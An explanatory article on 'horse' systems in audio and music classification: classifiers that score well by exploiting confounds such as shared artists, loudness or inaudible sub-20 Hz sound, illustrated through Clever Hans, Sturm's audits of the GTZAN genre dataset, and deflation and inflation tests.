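# Horse systems in audio, speech and music classification

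## What is a "horse" system, and why does a high score not reveal one?

A "horse" system is a program that appears to perform a human task, such as recognising a song's genre or telling a real voice from a synthetic one, but gets its answers from properties of the recordings that are unrelated to the task. The term comes from music information retrieval (MIR), the study of how to extract information such as genre, tempo or artist from music. It alludes to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed able to do arithmetic and caused a public controversy in 1904. Researchers have since found similar systems in fake speech detection, COVID-19 cough screening and the diagnosis of illness from the voice. In machine learning more broadly, the same behaviour is called "shortcut learning" or the "Clever Hans effect".

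### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, who had taught him for years much as one would teach a child. The horse tapped his right forefoot to give sums, dates, the notes of a chord and the positions of letters in a table. He also answered strangers when his owner was away. One of them, a sceptical zoologist named Schillings, left convinced. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no deliberate tricks and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind, and it recommended further study. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not claimed.

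The psychologist Carl Stumpf continued the study, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how he changed one condition of the questioning at a time and observed the effect on the answers. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When the questioner knew the number on the card he showed the horse, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew the number, Hans was right in 8% of 49 trials. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue could not explain the failures. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers.

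Hans was therefore getting information from the questioner, and Pfungst tested his senses in turn to find out how. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could still see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures. An earlier test with smaller blinders had given less clear results because Hans strained to look around them, and in about a third of the trials nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner.

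Pfungst then worked out the signal by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. (Hans responded even when the questioner turned his back, so the cue was not a facial expression, as retellings sometimes claim.) Finally, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the horse had tapped 14 times, and got 14 as the answer.

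### Sturm's definition

The MIR researcher Bob Sturm applied the name to software in *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"* (2014). In *On horses in MIR* (2014), a message to a conference discussion group, he repeated his definition of a horse as a system "appearing capable of a remarkable human feat", such as recognising genre from an audio signal, that actually works by using irrelevant characteristics, or confounds. These are properties of the recordings that predict the label in a dataset but are not part of the task. Because the confound and the label occur together in the data, a score cannot show which of them the system recognises.

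The same message says that the word is "not meant to be an aspersion". For Sturm, whether a horse is useful depends on whether a system that relies on confounded characteristics can still meet its users' requirements. Sturm's blog post *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* gives the example of a program that seemed to recognise seven rhythms but was in fact estimating tempo, because each rhythm in the dataset had its typical tempo. Such a program might work well wherever every dance keeps to its usual tempo, but it would be a poor guide to rhythm anywhere else. Researchers disagree about which cues are legitimate for a given purpose, but the definition of a horse requires only a statement of what the system is supposed to be doing.

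### How an audio classifier works

A computer stores a recording as a long list of numbers. Ten seconds of single-channel sound, sampled 22,050 times a second, makes a list of 220,500 numbers. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) describes a music classifier as a feature extractor, which reduces the list to a more compact description, followed by a learned rule, which maps that description to a label such as "waltz" or "tango".

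A common description is the spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. Because it can be displayed as a picture, many researchers feed it to a network designed for images. In newer systems, a large pretrained network supplies the features. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built a classifier of this kind for everyday sounds. They averaged the pretrained network's features over each whole clip and trained a small network on the result, with one output for each class. The average includes everything audible in the clip, including sounds the label doesn't name.

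During training, an algorithm adjusts the rule until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. This procedure doesn't specify which property of the sound makes a waltz a waltz. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives this as the first reason why models pick up irrelevant cues. It adds that training tends to favour whichever pattern is easier to learn, and that a model may rely on an irrelevant cue instead of the relevant features when those features are noisier.

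Researchers then test the system on recordings they held back. Bolaños and her co-authors used 80% of their clips for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the test, a typical split. Because the test clips are new to the system, a good score rules out mere memorisation of individual recordings, but it cannot rule out reliance on an accidental pattern in the collection. If all the tangos came from one record label and all the waltzes from another, a random split would put recordings from both labels in both the training and test sets, and a rule that recognised the sound of the mastering would do as well in the test as in training.

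Even so, researchers have often taken a high score as proof of the ability. In 2002, George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook introduced the genre collection now known as GTZAN and concluded from better-than-random results on it that their features carried information about musical genre. According to Sturm, MIREX, an annual evaluation of music information retrieval systems, ranked thousands of systems in its first ten years by how many of a dataset's labels they reproduced. *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) found the same inference still in use, although slight and irrelevant changes to the audio can make such systems fail.

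### A worked example

*On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014) describes a hypothetical dataset in which every excerpt with singing is loud and every excerpt without singing is quiet. A system that measured only loudness would get a perfect score without being able to recognize singing. If loudness matched the label in only 90% of the recordings, the system could still reach 90% accuracy.

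Suppose a collection has 1,000 recordings, half with singing and half without, and 200 of them, split evenly between the two classes, are held back as a test. In both parts, 90% of the recordings with singing are loud and 90% of the others are quiet. The rule "loud means singing" then labels 90 of the 100 test recordings with singing correctly, and 90 of the 100 without, so it scores 90%. In 200 new recordings, also split evenly, loudness is unrelated to singing and half of each class is loud. The rule gets 50 right in each class and scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

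Most real systems probably mix cue and content, and the mixture is where the score becomes truly uninformative. Suppose a system decides by loudness in a randomly chosen share *w* of recordings, and in the rest uses a real ability to recognise singing that is right 90% of the time. Its score on the collection's own test part is

0.9*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9,

whatever the value of *w*. On the new recordings it is

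0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.4*w*,

which gives 90% for a system that never uses loudness, 70% for one that uses it half the time and 50% for one that uses nothing else. A larger test part cut from the same collection would pin down the 90% more precisely and would still leave *w* unknown. Worse, a system that ignored loudness and recognised singing 85% of the time would lose to the loudness rule in the test. A researcher who picked the better score would pick the horse.

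Thibault Langlois, replying to Sturm's message, suggested training on one very large collection and testing on a completely separate one, which would make a horse less likely. This helps when the cue is an accident of one collection, but less when the cue also exists outside it. The 2024 survey calls the first kind of correlation "sampling-induced", such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds, and the second "world-induced", such as waterbirds being found on water more often than landbirds. A second set of photographs would probably lack the signature but would almost certainly show the water. Hans relied on a world-induced correlation. Schillings was in effect a new test set, since he had nothing to do with the horse's training, and Hans passed because Schillings moved his head as well.

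### The measures, and what guessing earns

Papers on horse systems report their results using five main measures. Each measure compares the system's outputs with the labels, so the loudness rule does equally well on all of them.

| Measure | Definition | Guessing earns | Loudness rule, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of all recordings that the system labels correctly | 50% with two equally large classes, 10% with ten | 90% |
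| Mean recall | The share of each class's recordings that the system labels correctly, averaged over the classes | 50% with two classes, whatever their sizes | 90% |
| Weighted F1 | For each class, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of the system's uses of a label that are right), averaged with larger classes counting for more | About 0.5 with two equally large classes, more if one is larger | 0.90 |
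| Equal error rate (EER) | The error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent; lower is better | 50% | 10% |
| AUC | The probability that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one | 0.5 | 0.90 |

When one class is much larger than the other, guessing can produce a fairly high score. The official test part of Extended DAIC, a collection of clinical interviews used to study depression, has 17 depressed and 39 non-depressed participants. A program that always answered "not depressed" would have an accuracy of 70% and a weighted F1 of 0.57. Its mean recall across the two classes would be only 50%, so mean recall is a safer measure for such unequal classes.

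Bolaños and colleagues measured the effect described in the worked example on real recordings, using mean recall. For each of five sounds, they trained one classifier on clips in which a second sound always accompanied the target, and another on clips without the second sound. The classifier for liquids trained on clips with a woman speaking in the background scored 0.847 on test clips of the same kind, but 0.579 on clips without the speech, not far above guessing. The classifier trained without the speech scored 0.829 on clips like its own, so comparing the two classifiers on test clips like those they were trained on would have favoured the worse one.

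Mean recall fell less for three other pairs, from 0.889 to 0.713 for birds with wind, from 0.897 to 0.767 for cars with a man's voice, and from 0.943 to 0.868 for applause with laughter. The clips themselves may explain part of the fall for birds, since a bird classifier trained without wind also did worse on the windless clips (0.762 against 0.845). There was no such difference for liquids, so the background speech probably explains the whole drop. The fifth classifier, for dogs with a ticking clock, scored about the same with and without the clock, which suggests that a system does not necessarily use a cue that is always present in training.

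### What a recording carries besides its content

Audio is especially prone to cues of this kind because a microphone picks up everything at once. In a photograph the bird and the water occupy different parts of the frame. In a recording the voice, the hum of the room and the noise of the equipment add up into a single signal, and each sample is the sum of all of them. A list of what a recording contains besides its content would include:

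- the microphone, its distance from the source and the gain setting;
- the room, with its echo and background noise;
- other people, such as an interviewer;
- file processing, such as compression, noise reduction and volume adjustment;
- editing, including where the recording starts and stops and how much silence is left at either end.

Traces of recording conditions can correlate with a label, for instance when patients were recorded at a hospital and healthy volunteers at a university. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for such traces in five collections of clinical speech and found that participants often don't speak in the first second of a recording. In TORGO, a collection of speech from people with and without dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used for speaking), 85% of the recordings had no detectable speech in the first second. In many files from other collections,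 they heard the experimenter or the noise of someone setting up.

A classifier can learn a lot from the parts of a recording without speech. One of the five collections, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma trained a classifier to identify the recording site instead of a diagnosis. They removed the speech using voice activity detection, software that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. The classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.89 on the non-speech parts, against 0.85 on the full recordings. After noise reduction, the score on the non-speech parts dropped to 0.66, which suggests that much of the information about the site was in the background noise.

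Loudness is one of the most common of these cues, since it depends on microphone placement, gain and distance as much as on the person or instrument. In *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN*, the independent researcher Bordovský trained an image network on spectrograms of 39 AI-generated piano tracks and 42 human recordings. The network separated them almost perfectly in validation. He then noticed that the two groups differed systematically in loudness, and concluded that factors other than the music may have influenced the result.

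*SpurAudio* (2026) is a benchmark that tests few-shot classifiers, which learn new classes from a handful of examples, both with the familiar background and with a changed one. In its experiments, information about the background was mostly in the magnitude of the feature vectors (the lists of numbers that represent each clip), while information about the foreground sound was mostly in their direction. When the background changed, performance dropped less for classifiers that compared clips by direction alone than for those that also used magnitude. A classifier trained on thousands of clips may store its background cues differently.

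## What did music genre classifiers learn from the GTZAN collection?

GTZAN, which Tzanetakis and Cook introduced in 2002, consists of 1,000 music excerpts of about 30 seconds each, with 100 in each of ten genres: blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. Tzanetakis and Cook reported an accuracy of 61% on it, where random guessing would score 10%. GTZAN was one of the first public datasets in music information retrieval, and it became the usual test of a genre classifier. In *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, Sturm (2014) surveyed nearly 500 publications on genre recognition and found that about 100 used GTZAN, including 49 that used no other collection. The highest reported accuracy rose until 2009 and then levelled off.

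Few of these researchers seem to have listened to the music. Outside his own work, Sturm found evidence in only five publications that someone had listened to any of the collection. In one of them, from 2006, Bergstra and colleagues wrote that the examples sounded well labelled and that no artist seemed to appear twice. In fact, the 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists.

### What the collection contains

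GTZAN came without titles or artists' names, so Sturm had to identify the excerpts. A fingerprinting service, which matches the sound of a recording against a database of over 30 million songs, identified 606 of them. He identified 313 more by hand, and 81 remained unknown. From this he calculated that GTZAN has between 248 and 329 artists, very unevenly spread. Disco has at least 55 artists, while 35 of the 100 reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley.

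He then listened to the whole collection and catalogued its faults.

| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition (the same excerpt twice) | 50 | Thirteen Coleman Hawkins excerpts in jazz each appear twice |
| Recording repetition (two parts of one recording) | 21 suspected | Two parts of Vince Gill's "Never Knew Lonely" in country |
| Version repetition (the same song performed differently) | 13 | "Enter Sandman" by Metallica, and a parody of it |
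| Artist repetition | At most 329 artists in 1,000 excerpts | Nine artists make up all of blues |
| Potential mislabelling | 52 | A zydeco song in country |
| Distortion | 15 excerpts listed | The last 25 seconds of one reggae excerpt are useless |

Sturm argues that anyone who tests a system on GTZAN has to take its repeated artists and versions into account, though he does not think the repetition is necessarily a fault.

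Wrong labels are harder to count than copies because genres have no agreed boundaries. Sturm used the tags that listeners had given the songs and artists on the music site last.fm. He collected the tags common in each GTZAN category and measured how strongly each excerpt's own tags matched each category. GTZAN labels "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun as country, but the excerpt scored 16 for country and 150 for blues, a category that includes a good deal of zydeco. Seventy-four excerpts matched another category at least as well as their own or matched none. He set aside 22 of them because their tags were missing or plainly wrong, which left 52.

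Sturm calculated that a perfect classifier would have an accuracy of only 94.8% on GTZAN, because it would disagree with the labels of those 52 excerpts. Six published systems had scores close to this limit, and he traced all six scores to mistakes in how their designers had run the test.

One excerpt, from Queen's "Tie Your Mother Down", appears in GTZAN under both metal and rock, so no system that gives the same answer to the same sound can label both copies correctly. In *Re-Evaluating the Scattering Transform*, Rodríguez-Algarra and Sturm (2015) trained six classifiers on a random split of GTZAN, and all six labelled the metal copy as rock. This is the expected result for a classifier that had the rock copy in its training data.

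### The artist effect

Repeated artists matter more to the scores than repeated excerpts. Songs by the same artist share a voice, a band and often a studio and producer. In most genre collections, they also all have the same genre label. If an artist's songs are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can recognise the singer or the sound of the production and assign the genre it learned for them. MIR researchers call the resulting inflation of scores the "artist effect". The "album effect" is the narrower case in which songs from one album are in both sets, so they share the mastering as well.

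In *Improvements of Audio-Based Music Similarity and Genre Classification* (2005), Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer recommended an artist filter, which puts all of an artist's songs in either the training set or the test set. They gave each song the label of the most similar other song in the collection. On 729 tracks from a genre recognition contest, accuracy was 79% without the filter and 64% with it. On their own collection of 2,522 tracks, it fell from 71% to 27%. Their contest entry had scored 84% on the contest's own test set. They attributed this high score to the organisers splitting each album's tracks between training and test, an example of the album effect.

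Losing an irrelevant cue probably explains only part of the fall from 71% to 27%. The larger collection had 22 genres, some overlapping (jazz and jazz guitar, for instance), with only three to six artists in each. In a genre with three artists, an artist filter leaves only two, who may sound nothing like the third. The filtered score therefore also reflects how little of each genre the collection covers. It is still the more relevant score, since anyone who knows the artist of a new song could look up the genre in a list.

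Flexer (2007), in *A Closer Look on Artist Filters for Musical Genre Classification*, showed that the artist effect can change which method looks best. He compared three methods on the same 729 contest tracks. The first built a statistical model of each training song's short-term spectrum and gave a test song the genre of the song whose model fit it best. The second built a single model for each genre. The third compared songs by their fluctuation patterns, which describe how loudness rises and falls in each frequency band.

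| Method | Accuracy without artist filter | Accuracy with artist filter |
|---|---|---|
| One spectral model per song | 75.7% | 58.5% |
| One spectral model per genre | 69.0% | 61.2% |
| Fluctuation patterns | 63.1% | 55.6% |

The song models were significantly better than both alternatives without the filter, but their advantage disappeared with it. Flexer also found that the song models, which gained the most from shared artists, were the most likely to pick a nearest training song by the same artist as the test song. They did so 48.84% of the time, compared with 24.69% for fluctuation patterns.

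Flexer's results with the artist filter are noisier. For the song models, the standard deviation across test rounds was about 10 points, compared with about 3 without the filter. Jazz and blues together had only five artists, so some of the ten rounds contained no jazz or blues. Flexer checked that the differences would not have been significant even with the smaller spread. He concluded that researchers should reconsider all music classification results obtained without an artist filter.

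Sturm made the same comparison on GTZAN with five kinds of classifier. He trained each on half of the collection and tested it on the other half, first splitting the collection at random and then by hand so that the halves shared no artists. Mean recall fell by between 7 points, for the simplest classifier, and 25 points, for one called MAPsCAT. On the random halves, MAPsCAT was significantly better than the three simple classifiers he used as baselines. With the artists separated, it no longer differed significantly from two of them. MAPsCAT and another system, SRCAM, had earlier scored 83% on GTZAN, but both now scored below 56%.

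Removing the repeated excerpts while leaving the artists mixed made little difference to most of the classifiers. The score of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples and so benefits directly from duplicates, fell from 63% to just under 60%. Separating the artists lowered scores most for blues. SRCAM's F1 score for blues fell by 62 points when Sturm separated the artists and removed the copies. One half of the data then had blues by John Lee Hooker, Kelly Joe Phelps, Magic Slim and Buckwheat Zydeco, and the other had blues by Robert Johnson, Stevie Ray Vaughan, Clifton Chenier and others. Learning the sound of the first group evidently helped little in classifying the second.

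### Sound that nobody can hear

An artist filter shows that a score depends on shared artists, but not which property of the sound identifies the artist. *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) looked for such a property in systems by Joakim Andén and Stéphane Mallat, which were among the best then reported on GTZAN, with accuracies of up to 91.4%.

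Five of the six systems used features from the scattering transform. Its first-order form passes a recording through 85 filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies, and records how much energy comes out of each. The second-order form also measures how quickly the energy in each band fluctuates, which gives 747 numbers instead of 85. A support vector machine then assigns a genre by comparing these features with those of selected training examples. The sixth system used an ordinary spectrogram with a frequency scale that approximates human pitch perception.

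Before running any experiments, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues read the published code to find out which frequencies each number described. They found that 12 of the 85 first-order numbers came from bands centred below 20 Hz, the usual lower limit of human hearing. The classifier could still use these numbers.

They then made three interventions, changing one part of the experiment each time.

The systems were trained and tested on two splits of the collection. The first was random, with 75% of each genre for training and 25% for testing. The second left out 70 repeated or distorted recordings and divided the rest by hand into 640 for training and 290 for testing, with no artist in both. Every system scored 15 to 25 points lower on the second split.

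Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues replaced the support vector machine with a decision tree because it is difficult to see which inputs a support vector machine depends on. A decision tree sorts recordings by testing one number at a time. The trees showed a similar gap between the splits, scoring 71.6% on the random split and 42.4% on the filtered one with first-order features. The researchers then trained a separate tree on each of the 85 numbers. Scores on the two splits differed most clearly for the bands near or beyond the limits of hearing.

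The next tree used only the 12 numbers from below 20 Hz. On the random split it scored 60.4%, almost the same as the 61% that Tzanetakis and Cook reported in 2002 for a system using the audible music. On the filtered split it scored 22.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Finally, they went back to the support vector machines and altered the test recordings but not the training recordings. A filter reduced everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, leaving at most a thousandth of the energy there. They compared the filtered and unfiltered recordings by ear and heard no difference. Changing a recording without changing its genre is also a general test for horses.

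The table gives the mean recall of each system in percent.

| Features | Andén and Mallat's result | Random split | Filtered split | Random split, test sound below 20 Hz reduced | Filtered split, test sound below 20 Hz reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch-scaled spectrogram | 82.0 | 78.0 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 30.1 |
| First-order scattering | 80.9 | 79.2 | 55.0 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| Second-order scattering | 89.3 | 88.0 | 66.5 | 50.8 | 44.5 |
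| Time-frequency scattering | 90.7 | 87.2 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 55.1 |
| Time-frequency scattering, adaptive | 91.4 | 85.6 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 44.5 |
| Third-order scattering | 89.4 | 83.6 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 53.2 |

An inaudible change lowered the first-order system's score on the random split by almost 48 points. The systems with more elaborate features lost less, but even the least affected dropped by about 19 points. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues concluded that these systems used inaudible sound to reproduce GTZAN's labels, and they disputed that this sound was relevant to the problem GTZAN was meant to pose.

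They also concluded that the split and the inaudible sound are separate influences, although the two interact. Recall for classical music rose on the filtered split but fell after the test recordings were filtered. Recall for country fell in the first case and rose in the second.

These systems were probably only partly horses. When the training and test sets shared no artists and almost all sound below 20 Hz was removed, the time-frequency system still reached 55%, more than five times chance, so it must have picked up something audible that carries over from one artist to another. The experiment doesn't show whether this was rhythm, instrumentation or another cue that nobody has thought to remove.

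### How to read the drops

The tree and the filter measure different things. The tree that scored 60.4% shows that the sound below 20 Hz contained a lot of information about GTZAN's labels. The drop to 22.5% with unfamiliar artists suggests that most of this information identified artists or recordings and had little to do with genre as such. (If rock records in general had a characteristic rumble, the tree would have recognised it in new rock artists too.)

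The drop after filtering shows that the trained systems depended on these numbers, but it probably overstates how much useful information they got from them. This type of support vector machine uses the overall distance between a new example and its stored ones. If 12 of 85 numbers take values that never occurred in training, the distance to every stored example changes, and the answers may go wrong even if the remaining 73 numbers would have been enough. The results on the filtered split give some reason to suspect this. The first-order system lost 33 points there when the low frequencies were removed, although a tree that used only those frequencies had scored just 12 points above guessing. Training a new system on filtered recordings would show how much of the score could be recovered from audible sound. The 2016 study recommends removing the low frequencies before training but gives no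 results for systems trained that way.

The study also did not establish where the low-frequency signal came from. Sturm notes that Tzanetakis and Cook deliberately included excerpts of varying sound quality. Turntable rumble, a constant offset added by recording equipment, or the filters used in mastering could each leave a trace below 20 Hz that differs between sources. Any of these would fit the results, and there is no way to tell which is responsible without a record of how each excerpt was made.

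The filtered split removes the overlap, but it also changes the training data. It has 640 training recordings, 15% fewer than the roughly 750 in the random split, and they come from fewer artists. Some of the 15-to-25-point drop in scores may therefore come from poorer training. Sturm's earlier experiment suggests that this is not the main reason, because his random and artist-filtered halves were about equal in size and scores still fell by 7 to 25 points. A difference in musical variety is hard to remove, however, because separating the artists means the training data lacks any kind of music that only the test artists play.

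Both experiments also depended on particular divisions made by hand. In a test of 290 recordings, a score near 55% has a sampling error of about 3 points, so chance in the choice of recordings can't explain the whole drop, but a different assignment of artists could have made it noticeably larger or smaller. The effect varied widely by genre in Rodríguez-Algarra and Sturm's 2015 experiment, which used the same two splits. Averaged over the six feature sets, accuracy fell by 49 points for rock and 1.3 for pop, but rose by 2.2 for metal and by 8.8 for classical, which reached a perfect score.

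They also listed the 29 excerpts that every scattering-based system got wrong on the filtered split. Four were by the zydeco musician Clifton Chenier, which the systems classified as rock instead of blues, and four were by A Tribe Called Quest, which they classified as pop instead of hip hop. In the random split, the training set would normally have included other songs by these artists. Calling Chenier "rock" may be a failure to recognise blues or a reasonable response to a category that mixes Robert Johnson with zydeco, and GTZAN's labels aren't enough to decide which.

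Members of the group returned to this problem in 2019 with a more general procedure for measuring the effect of a confound.

### The bag of frames

Research on classifying environmental sound went through a similar correction. The song models that Flexer tested use a "bag of frames" approach, which cuts a recording into very short frames, describes the spectrum of each and keeps only the overall distribution, ignoring their order. In 2007, Jean-Julien Aucouturier and colleagues reported that this was enough to classify urban soundscapes, such as streets and parks, but not music with several instruments. Their result suggested that a classifier can recognise a street by its average sound, without picking out events such as a passing car.

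In 2015, Mathieu Lagrange and colleagues, including Aucouturier himself, repeated the approach on other collections of soundscapes and got much poorer results. They concluded that the recordings within each class of the original collection had been unusually similar. Each test recording therefore closely resembled some of the training recordings, and matching the average texture was enough to find them. This is like the artist effect, but with similar recordings instead of songs by the same artist. The GTZAN systems used obviously irrelevant sounds, whereas this classifier used texture, which is part of what makes a street sound like a street. The mistake was to infer from one uniform collection that texture would be sufficient elsewhere.

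### GTZAN in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use GTZAN. *Music Genre Classification Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) is based on it and calls it a standard benchmark. *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) lists GTZAN genre classification as one of its tasks.

Zhang and Qu (2026), in *ResMamba*, report 88.99% accuracy on GTZAN for a new neural network, the highest in their comparison. They randomly divided the tracks within each genre into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set. They write that training and test share no audio because each track was kept whole, but GTZAN contains 50 exact repetitions, and they used all 999 readable files, including the copies. When two copies have the same genre label, a split of this kind puts them in different parts about 80% of the time, and the network is then tested on each copy after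 training on the other.

They also don't separate artists between training and test data on GTZAN, which makes their analysis by genre hard to interpret. Their network classified 93 of the 100 blues excerpts correctly, which they take as a sign that blues has a highly distinctive sound. But the category has only nine artists, so nearly every test excerpt would have had others by the same musician in the training data. The high accuracy could just as well come from the distinctive sound of individual artists, such as Robert Johnson.

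Zhang and Qu say they chose their split to match earlier studies. This is probably a large part of why researchers still test without an artist filter, since a new system tested with one would look worse than old ones tested without it. None of the four published results in their comparison table comes from an artist-filtered split. Two come from studies that cut songs into short segments and allowed segments of one song into both the training and test sets, which Zhang and Qu say typically inflates accuracy. They mention one result from an artist-filtered split with near-duplicates removed, 82.4% by Yang and colleagues, but leave it out of the table as not directly comparable. Their own system beats the best published result in the table by 0.35 points. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of the system's score across the five parts, 1.58 points, and much smaller than the 15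 points or more by which changing the split moved the scores of the 2016 systems.

Newer collections make an artist filter easier to apply because they come with artists' names and a standard split. Zhang and Qu used the official split by artist for the medium-sized version of the Free Music Archive (FMA) dataset, which has 25,000 tracks in 16 genres. Their network scored 65.75%, against 62.99% for a standard image network trained the same way. This lead of 2.76 points was a little smaller than the 3.61 points it had over the same network on GTZAN, but it is better evidence for the design than the GTZAN score because the split kept artists separate. On the smaller version of FMA, they went back to a random split by track, again to match earlier work.

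Another large collection, MTG-Jamendo, has over 55,000 tracks by about 16,000 artists. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026), a study of generative audio models, uses one of MTG-Jamendo's official splits, in which no artist appears in more than one part.

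## How does changing a recording in ways that should not matter expose a horse?

An artist filter changes which recordings a system learns from, but a researcher can also leave a trained system as it is and alter the test recordings. An "irrelevant transformation" is an alteration that leaves the true label the same for human listeners. If listeners would still call an altered recording country music, a system that recognises country music should still label it country. Examples include removing sound below 20 Hz, as Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues did, adjusting the bass and treble slightly, speeding up the tempo by a few percent, and raising the pitch by a fraction of a semitone.

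Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the task. Turning down the treble doesn't change whether a recording contains singing, but it could change whether the recording should be labelled "lo-fi" or "hi-fi".

### Three tests from 2012

Sturm (2012), in *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, rebuilt two leading genre classifiers and trained them on GTZAN. AdaBFFs summarises the spectrum of each three-second stretch and combines 2,500 very simple decision rules. SRCAM measures how fast the energy in each frequency band fluctuates and searches for the mixture of training examples that best reproduces a new recording. Their mean accuracies were 77.6% and 82.0%.

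Sturm first looked at their mistakes. He divided the collection into training and test parts in ten different ways, so that each system classified every excerpt ten times. AdaBFFs gave ten of the disco excerpts the same wrong label every time, and SRCAM did so with twelve. Some errors were reasonable, such as both systems mislabelling a slow passage in which Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer sing over piano and strings, without the drums and bass typical of disco. Others were less reasonable. AdaBFFs always labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock, and SRCAM always labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" as hip hop. This is the weakest of the three tests, because every classifier makes errors and the training sets overlapped so much that the same errors were likely to recur.

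For the second test, Sturm passed a 30-second excerpt of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, through a bank of 94 filters that he could switch on or off. Both systems labelled the original as country. By choosing different combinations, Sturm got AdaBFFs to give the excerpt all ten GTZAN labels and SRCAM to give it eight. He got similar results with songs by Megadeth and Bel Biv DeVoe. He described the changes as often minor, but not all of them were. With most of the filters on, AdaBFFs produced four of the labels (disco, pop, reggae and rock), so the others apparently took harsher filtering.

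In the third test, Sturm combined random sets of four loops from the music program GarageBand and kept the combinations that each system assigned to a genre with very high confidence. He then played one such excerpt per genre and system to 20 people who had already named the genres of ten real GTZAN excerpts without a mistake. On average, they matched the system's label for 1.85 of the 20 excerpts, about what guessing would give, and nobody matched more than four. The excerpt that SRCAM had labeled reggae had a loud banjo, and 90% of the listeners called it country.

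This shows that these systems could be highly confident about a genre even when the music lacked the features people associate with it. It is weaker evidence of how the systems handled real songs, because random stacks of loops are unlike anything in GTZAN. A classifier that had learned something real about reggae could still give absurd answers to such material.

### Deflation and inflation

In the 2014 paper that introduced the word "horse", Sturm presented a simple method for finding out whether a system's score comes from confounded characteristics. He applied it in two experiments to three leading systems and concluded that all three had excellent scores without using musical knowledge. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, by Fabien Gouyon, Sturm and three others, adapts the method to a simpler question, whether a recording contains singing. It gives the procedure for lowering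 a score, called "deflation", as an algorithm:

1. Run the trained system on the test recordings and note which ones it labels correctly.
2. Generate a random filter that alters the sound without changing the right answer.
3. Apply the filter to the recordings noted in step 1 and run the system on them again.
4. Keep the filtered version of each recording that the system now gets wrong. Return the others to their original state.
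5. Repeat with a new filter until the score is no better than guessing.

"Inflation" applies the same procedure to the recordings that the system gets wrong, and stops when the score is close to perfect. The filters don't accumulate, so each recording in the final test set has passed through at most one filter.

Changing the recordings does not change the system or its ability to recognise singing. The researchers therefore argue that if such changes can move its score between chance and nearly 100%, the score is not a valid indicator of that ability. They apply the same reasoning to comparisons. If one set of harmless changes makes system A score significantly better than system B, and another makes B score significantly better than A, the original ranking does not show which one recognises singing better.

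Each filter in this study divides the sound into 96 frequency bands and turns down a random selection of them by up to 20 decibels. That is enough to hear, but listeners only have to agree that the singing is still there. (In 2012, Sturm had switched whole bands off.)

The researchers also needed a definition of "no better than guessing" that would work with unequal classes. In CAL500, one of their three collections, 444 of the 502 songs have singing, so a program that always answered "vocals" would be right 88% of the time. They therefore considered every guesser that answers "vocals" with some fixed probability *p*. Suppose a system correctly labels *x* of the *n* recordings with singing and *y* of the *m* recordings without. The chance that a guesser does at least as well on both is

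P(*X* ≥ *x*) × P(*Y* ≥ *y*),

where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *p*, and *Y* one with *m* trials and probability 1 − *p*. They took the value of *p* that makes this chance largest. If the result was above 1%, they counted the system as no better than guessing.

The researchers tested SVMBFFs, VQMM and a version of SRCAM. SVMBFFs uses averages and standard deviations of simple spectral measurements. VQMM turns a recording into a sequence of symbols from a set of 75 and models which symbol tends to follow which. The other two collections had 2,349 and 1,677 recordings. The researchers corrected the singing labels by listening and made sure no artist appeared in both the training and test parts, so neither wrong labels nor the artist effect can explain the results.

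The table gives the F1 score averaged over the two classes, as a range across the three collections.

| System | Original test recordings | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| SVMBFFs | 0.70–0.86 | 0.89–1.00 |
| VQMM | about 0.75 | 0.95–0.98 |
| SRCAM | 0.76–0.86 | 0.97–0.99 |

Deflation reduced all three systems to the level of guessing, and both procedures took only a few rounds. The researchers also compared the systems in pairs on every test set, and in all 48 comparisons they could make whichever system they chose perform significantly better than the other.

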